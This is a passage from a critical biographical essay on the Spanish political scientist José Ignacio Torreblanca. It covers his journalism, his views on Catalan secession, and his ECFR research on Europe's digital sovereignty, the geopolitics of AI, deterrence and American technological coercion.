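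El País must consult its journalists about a new editor, but their vote does not bind the board. Gallego-Díaz won 97 per cent of the vote, while Caño had received 42.9 per cent four years earlier. Ara gives these figures in its obituary, *Farewell to Soledad Gallego-Díaz, soul of 'El País'* (2026), which says that her mission was to return the paper to its progressive origins after a period of "open hostility" to Sánchez and his party. As a pro-independence Catalan newspaper, Ara had little reason to be kind to Caño. But Negredo, Vara and colleagues also describe a new management team and a revised editorial position in *Spain*, their survey of the country's media for the Reuters Institute in Oxford.

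Torreblanca left that month, and Máriam Martínez-Bascuñán, a political theorist, took over as opinion editor. In July the paper removed the outside members of its editorial board, among them the former Socialist leader Alfredo Pérez Rubalcaba. Torreblanca's departure was one of several changes under the paper's new editor. His UNED biography gives the dates of his editorship but no reason for its end, and the timing alone does not show whether he resigned or the new editor replaced him.

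### El Mundo

In September 2018 he returned to ECFR and began a weekly opinion column in El Mundo, El País's main rival and a more conservative newspaper. He named the column Café Steiner, after his old blog, and it still appears there. He also sits on the editorial boards of the magazines *Política Exterior* and *Ethic*.

A month after the move, Torreblanca gave his view of the Catalan crisis in *La nada secesionista* (2018) ("The Secessionist Nothingness"), a review in the magazine Letras Libres of a book by Pau Luque, a philosopher of law. He called the autumn of 2017 the most dangerous moment for Spanish democracy since the attempted coup of February 1981, and complained that the separatists had not produced one idea worth debating.

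Following Luque, he argues that the separatists failed three times. Neither international law nor the constitution gave Catalonia a right to secede. The separatists could still have sought a broad agreement to discuss the question, as happened in Canada, but they chose to act alone. Then they overrode the opposition in parliament and held a referendum with no minimum turnout and only one possible result. Torreblanca concludes that they have lost any claim to raise secession for many years to come, and that decentralisation is the only liberal way to accommodate different identities in one state.

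Torreblanca is persuasive about the separatists' conduct but says much less about the government's. Ignacio Sánchez-Cuenca, another political scientist, had argued that Spanish democracy did not rise to the occasion. Torreblanca answers that the facts show "exactly the opposite" and that the separatists were the ones who fell short of democratic standards. Both claims could be true, and he does not discuss the police violence of 1 October.

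Torreblanca and Carlin quarrelled in 2017, but both opposed independence and thought that emotion drove the movement. Torreblanca held this against the movement, because a sense of grievance may have no real basis and nobody can test it. Carlin thought that resentment was a political fact whatever its basis, and that a government that wanted to keep the country together should have responded with courtesy and talks.

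Since then, Torreblanca has continued to write about subjects other than Catalonia. For a book published in 2019, he wrote a chapter on whether the far-right party Vox would last, and in 2023 he wrote an essay whose title translates as "A country that makes pacts is a country that makes progress". In April 2025, three months into Trump's second term, he wrote for Letras Libres again, publishing "La hora de la independencia de Europa" ("The hour of Europe's independence").

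## How technology and AI entered his research

Torreblanca began working on technology during his first term at ECFR, before he left for El País. On 9 December 2015, ECFR held a workshop at the bank BBVA in Madrid, the first event in a project on Europe's "digital power". According to ECFR, the officials and company representatives who attended the series discussed topics including data protection, cybersecurity, venture capital and digital sovereignty. BBVA, Telefónica and the mobile mast operator Cellnex supported the project, according to European Sources Online. The two telecoms companies had a commercial interest in how the EU treated European network operators and their American rivals.

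The first results came out in 2016, when Torreblanca, Carla Hobbs and Andrew Puddephatt published the chapter "The Geo-economics of the Digital" in ECFR's *Connectivity Wars*, a collection on how states use trade, migration and infrastructure as weapons. The Spanish text, *La geoeconomía de lo digital*, describes a battle in which some countries and companies were moving to collect the gains of the digital revolution while others faced heavy losses. The three writers thought that markets still set the rules and that legislators were fighting multinationals expert at avoiding tax. A longer version, ECFR's *The New Great Game*, took its title from the nineteenth-century rivalry between the British and Russian empires in Central Asia. Torreblanca was still using that comparison ten years later, but by then he thought governments had replaced markets in setting the rules.

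After his return to ECFR, he and Hobbs edited *La soberanía digital de Europa* (2020), whose subtitle calls for Europe to go from regulator to superpower. The English edition, *Europe's Digital Sovereignty* (2020), lists Hobbs as sole editor. It came out in July, when the pandemic had just shown how much health services and the economy depended on technology. The book's main point was that Europe could not rely on regulation alone, or, as ECFR put it, "Referees do not win the game". Torreblanca's chapter covered disinformation, platforms and foreign agents. The contents page that Telefónica (2021) published also lists a preface by the company's chairman.

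### AI as a source of power

AI became a substantial part of this work in 2021, when Torreblanca and Ulrike Franke, a German specialist in military technology, wrote ECFR's *Geo-tech politics*. The EU had just proposed the first general law on AI. Franke and Torreblanca argued that the EU thought about technology almost entirely in economic terms. Twenty-one member states had published AI policy documents, and economics ministries had led the work on nearly all of them. Very few of the documents covered how AI might change the balance of power, and fewer still mentioned defence.

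Franke and Torreblanca divided the resulting dangers into dependence and interference. A country that controls a technology can withhold it, or threaten to, until others change their foreign policy. A country can also use technology to interfere directly, for example by spreading AI-generated videos of politicians. Technical standards create a subtler dependence, because they are expensive to change once they are widely used. They therefore wanted the EU to set standards for trustworthy AI early. If it succeeded, Europeans would get safer systems and "AI made in Europe" might become a selling point. If it waited, companies and other governments would write the rules.

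They also warned that EU members could become "digital colonies", especially of non-democratic states. Torreblanca was then mainly worried about China, and he and Franke proposed a data-privacy agreement between the EU and the United States so that the two powers could take on China together. The following year, in *The geopolitics of technology*, Ringhof and Torreblanca (2022) again recommended closer convergence with Washington.

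In February 2023, less than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Torreblanca and Víctor Muñoz published *Insights from an AI author*, a commentary in which they put four questions to the chatbot. According to its answers, it had no geopolitical consequences because it was a language model, though people could use it for military paperwork and disinformation. Muñoz and Torreblanca were right to find this unsatisfying, since a model's description of itself mostly reflects how its makers trained it.

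Their own analysis was more useful. They argued that if Microsoft used ChatGPT to overtake Google in search, one American company would replace another and little would change between states, but a Chinese winner would matter a great deal. They expected the EU to clash with AI companies over personal data, because the companies had trained language models on text from the internet and might be unable to remove an individual's information on request. They also foresaw automated lobbying, convincing fraudulent emails and the use of models to find weaknesses in old software. They called these effects "quite speculative" and thought AI still had a long way to go.

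By 2024 Torreblanca was writing about EU technology policy as a whole. He and his colleague Giorgos Verdi wrote ECFR's *Control-Alt-Deliver* for the incoming European Commission. The paper is built around three aims, each of which has a drawback.

| Aim | Cost or obstacle | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Light rules attract investment but may leave people's rights unprotected | Join up Europe's capital markets; remove duplicate rules; let companies test products under supervision |
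| Economic security | Making technology at home is slower and can alienate partners | A law to attract investment in critical technology; "Tech Clubs" with other countries |
| Global influence | Other governments no longer copy EU rules so readily | An EU ambassador for digital affairs; an international digital strategy |

Verdi and Torreblanca reported that the EU got more than four-fifths of its digital goods, services and infrastructure from abroad. They did not think regulation was the main reason. Some €300 billion of European savings went to the United States every year, and American AI companies had received $335 billion, while Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany had struggled to raise $500 million. But in September 2025 Mistral raised €1.7 billion, most of it from ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for producing advanced chips. That supports their view that European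 companies can grow under European rules if they can find the money, although it is only one example.

The EU published an international digital strategy in June 2025. By then Donald Trump was back in the White House, and Torreblanca was more worried about the United States than about China.

### What is new about this revolution

*Power, Geopolitics, Sovereignty and Technology* (Torreblanca, 2026) is his fullest account of the change. Spain's defence ministry published it in a yearbook in March and as a separate paper in May. He had made much the same argument in *Defending EU Democracy and Sovereignty from the New Geopolitics of Technology* (2025), an article for a Brazilian journal. The 2026 paper starts with irrigation and the first states, then moves to the steamships, machine guns and quinine that let Europeans conquer Africa. He argues that China's leaders remember how their country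 suffered for falling behind in the nineteenth century. He then picks out three features he thinks are new.

One is speed. Torreblanca says that the telephone took nearly half a century to reach a million users, whereas ChatGPT took five days and then reached 100 million in five months. Some of these figures are wrong. The United States alone had more than a million telephones by 1900, 24 years after Alexander Graham Bell's patent. He cites a Reuters article of 1 February 2023 for ChatGPT's 100 million users, but the service was only two months old then. Reuters had reported the bank UBS's estimate that it reached that number in January. Both technologies spread faster than he says, though the difference between them is still enormous.

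He also argues that security now extends to computer networks and to what people believe, since an attacker can disable a power grid or try to turn a population against its government. His main Spanish example is Catalonia in 2017, where he thinks a Russian influence operation became "the most serious external threat to national sovereignty" in the country's recent democratic history. One of his sources is an El País report by David Alandete, but he does not mention that critics disputed the newspaper's coverage. Russian state media did take an interest in the crisis, but he offers no evidence that Moscow changed the course of events, which a claim this large needs.

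The last is that states depend on private companies they cannot replace. In the Second World War governments could turn car factories over to making weapons, but no European government could quickly take over the work of a large cloud provider, an advanced chip plant or a satellite network. Microsoft and Amazon helped to protect Ukraine's data from Russian attack. But in September 2022 Elon Musk, a businessman, made a military decision for the country when he ordered a restriction on its access to Starlink, the satellite network its army used to communicate. Musk said he feared nuclear escalation.

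This is the strongest part of the paper, because it explains why owning technology matters even in peacetime and between allies.

### Kissinger and deterrence

Torreblanca takes his main argument about military AI from *The Age of AI* (2021), by Henry Kissinger, the former American secretary of state, Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. Deterrence works when a state believes that attacking would do it more harm than good. To judge that, it needs a fair idea of the other side's weapons and capabilities. Nuclear weapons met this condition well because governments could count them, inspectors could verify the count, and everyone had seen what they did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The United States and the Soviet Union could therefore reason about them in the same way, even though they disagreed about much else.

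A government does not know exactly what its own AI systems can do, let alone a rival's, and has no equivalent of counting missiles to find out. AI may also be most useful when the enemy does not know about it, so a state has reason to hide what it has and perhaps to strike first. Torreblanca concludes that without a new theory of deterrence and some form of international governance, AI will make the world less stable.

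The argument has merit, but it makes the nuclear age sound more orderly than it was. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, the Cuban missile crisis came in 1962, and the two superpowers did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972. People may be at a similarly early stage with AI. The comparison with the Manhattan Project, which Torreblanca also takes from Kissinger, is weaker. One government ran that project to build a bomb, whereas companies develop most advanced AI, as his own point about private power implies, and sell it for many purposes. An arms agreement would have to bind those companies too, and he does not explain how.

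Torreblanca focuses on what governments and companies will do with AI. In 2021, he and Franke wrote about biased systems, surveillance and autonomous weapons, and warned that military AI might erode nuclear deterrence. He does not discuss whether people could lose control of an advanced AI system in that work, the 2024 brief or the 2026 paper. He uses "uncontrolled escalation" to mean a conflict between states.

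### From regulator to "digital colony"

For years the EU benefited from technology it did not make, because Europeans could use American services while the EU still set the terms. Its market was so large that American companies accepted its privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and other countries copied it. This is the "Brussels effect", the spread of EU rules beyond the EU because companies want access to its market.

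Torreblanca thinks the United States undid this arrangement in stages. It first pressed Europeans to exclude Chinese suppliers, especially from 5G mobile networks, which left Europeans with fewer alternatives. It then used their dependence on American technology to demand exemptions from EU rules, and finally pushed the EU to bring its rules closer to American ones. By February 2025 Trump was calling the EU rules "extortion". Torreblanca warns that the EU may become a digital colony if it does not act.

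5G is a poor example of the first stage. As he and Franke pointed out in 2021, Europe has two of the world's leading suppliers of 5G equipment, and the United States has no comparable supplier. Excluding Huawei therefore did not make European networks depend on the United States, though it may have raised prices. Cloud computing fits his account much better.

In November 2024 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Trump imposed sanctions on the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, in February 2025, and Khan lost his Microsoft email account. Torreblanca writes that the United States forced Microsoft to withdraw the service, and that the case shows American companies must "comply first and litigate later".

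Microsoft gave a different version of events. It confirmed the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official, but said it had stayed in touch with the court throughout and had never suspended its services to the court as a whole. It also told The New York Times that it did not suspend the accounts of four of the court's judges when the administration sanctioned them that June. If so, sanctions do not automatically cut off a person's email, and companies have more room to resist than Torreblanca allows. Microsoft had good reason to reassure its European customers, but even in its version, a prosecutor in The Hague lost his email because of a decision in Washington, which is the risk that matters to Torreblanca.

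He proposes three responses to this risk. First, Europe should build its own capacity in fields such as chips, cloud computing and AI. Second, because that will take years, it also needs ways to resist technological coercion, in which a foreign power uses another's dependence on its technology to force a change of policy. Europe could break up the market power of the largest platforms, raise common funds, favour European suppliers in sensitive sectors and restrict imports of American digital services, in which the United States has a trade surplus. Third, it should protect elections and public debate by enforcing its laws on platforms.

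Together these would give the EU technological sovereignty, by which he means the ability to make decisions about technology according to its own interests and values, without being coerced through its dependencies. This does not require self-sufficiency. Until European alternatives exist, the EU can threaten to stop buying from its suppliers, but carrying out the threat would immediately hurt European companies. It would also hurt some countries more than others. Ireland, for instance, hosts the European headquarters of many American technology companies, and Torreblanca knows better than most how one reluctant government can delay the rest.

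### Interdependence with whom?

This is quite different from what he recommended in 2023. That October, *Strategic Interdependence*, a brief on middle powers that he co-wrote with Aydıntaşbaş, Barnes-Dacey and others, argued that the EU would "never be totally self-sufficient". In his own commentary, which a French site reprinted as *Pourquoi l'UE doit passer de l'autonomie stratégique à l'interdépendance stratégique*, he advised the EU to increase its interdependence with allies and reduce it with rivals by cutting its dependence on Russian gas and Chinese rare earths. He told a webinar held by ECIPE, a Brussels trade think tank, that strategic interdependence "changes the conversation" towards how Europe could get on better with other countries.

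By 2026 he thought the EU was more vulnerable to the United States than to China "precisely because of the depth of existing interdependence". The advice in 2023 had been to draw closer to countries including the United States.

He can fairly say that his support for interdependence was always conditional. In the earlier commentary, he wrote that states gain from it "if they choose when and how to depend on whom". In 2024 he and Verdi still favoured strategic interdependence, but they wanted the EU to protect itself against "the whims of US politics" and suggested partnerships with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Interdependence means that both sides would suffer from a break. In cloud computing Europe would suffer far more, so the relationship he now criticises is closer to dependence.

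Still, the 2023 advice relied on a fixed division of countries into allies and rivals. It would be better to judge suppliers by whether Europe could replace them if it had to, however friendly their governments are. He comes close to this in his recent work when he says the EU should examine its exposure to American companies as it has its exposure to Chinese ones.

### The quarrel over simpler rules

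In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the "digital omnibus", a package to simplify and soften several digital laws, including the GDPR and the AI Act, and to delay some of the AI Act's obligations. Torreblanca criticised the package the following month in ECFR's *Thrown under the omnibus*, arguing that it would make the EU easier to coerce.

He cited a meeting on 24 November at which EU representatives presented the package to their American counterparts. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, was unimpressed and said that any cut in the 50 per cent American tariffs on European steel and aluminium would depend on the EU weakening two other laws: the Digital Markets Act, which limits the power of the largest platforms, and the Digital Services Act, which governs how platforms deal with illegal and harmful content. Torreblanca concluded that concessions only encourage the US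 administration to ask for more.

The episode shows that the omnibus won the EU nothing from Washington, but it is weaker evidence that the omnibus encouraged the demand. Neither law Lutnick named is on Torreblanca's list of those in the package, and American companies had objected to both for years. Lutnick might well have made the same demand if the Commission had proposed nothing.

There is an economic case for the package, whether or not it pleases Americans. In his September 2024 report to the Commission on Europe's weak competitiveness, Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, found that inconsistent and restrictive rules held back innovative companies at every stage of their growth. Large American companies can pay a department of lawyers to deal with these rules, which small European companies can't afford. If simpler rules help European companies grow, they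 will eventually make Europe less dependent, as Torreblanca wants.

He agrees that European companies face overlapping obligations, and in 2024 he and Verdi had asked the EU to untangle its regulatory "jumble". But he thinks fragmented markets and a shortage of capital do more harm, and that the omnibus weakens protections in the name of simplification. He would rather see the existing rules enforced first. He says GDPR enforcement has stalled because so much of it falls to Ireland.

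The two sides are partly talking about different changes. Nobody loses anything if companies report a cyberattack once instead of several times, but people do lose something if companies get more discretion over personal data. The largest American platforms, which hold the most data, stand to gain a good deal from that discretion. Torreblanca is more convincing about changes of this kind than about the package as a whole. Luminate, a foundation that campaigns for tighter control of technology companies, helped fund the commentary, according to a note in it.

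### Coercion, X and the Spanish regulator

He now leads an ECFR project called "Defending the European Union from Technological Coercion". ECFR lists two of his recent briefs. One is about how Europeans can resist American economic pressure. The other argues that defence alone is no longer enough against hybrid attacks, which combine methods such as sabotage, hacking and disinformation, and that Europeans should therefore hit back.

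Torreblanca's work has also come to focus on Elon Musk himself. In January 2025, when Musk was backing the far-right Alternative for Germany before a German election, Torreblanca was among the experts who responded to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). In *Musk's war on European democracy*, a 2026 commentary for ECFR, he proposes two remedies for political interference through Musk's social network, X, and urges the EU to "open up X and fight back".

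He is also a member of the ideas laboratory of AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency. The government set up the agency in A Coruña, and it is one of the national bodies responsible for enforcing the AI Act.
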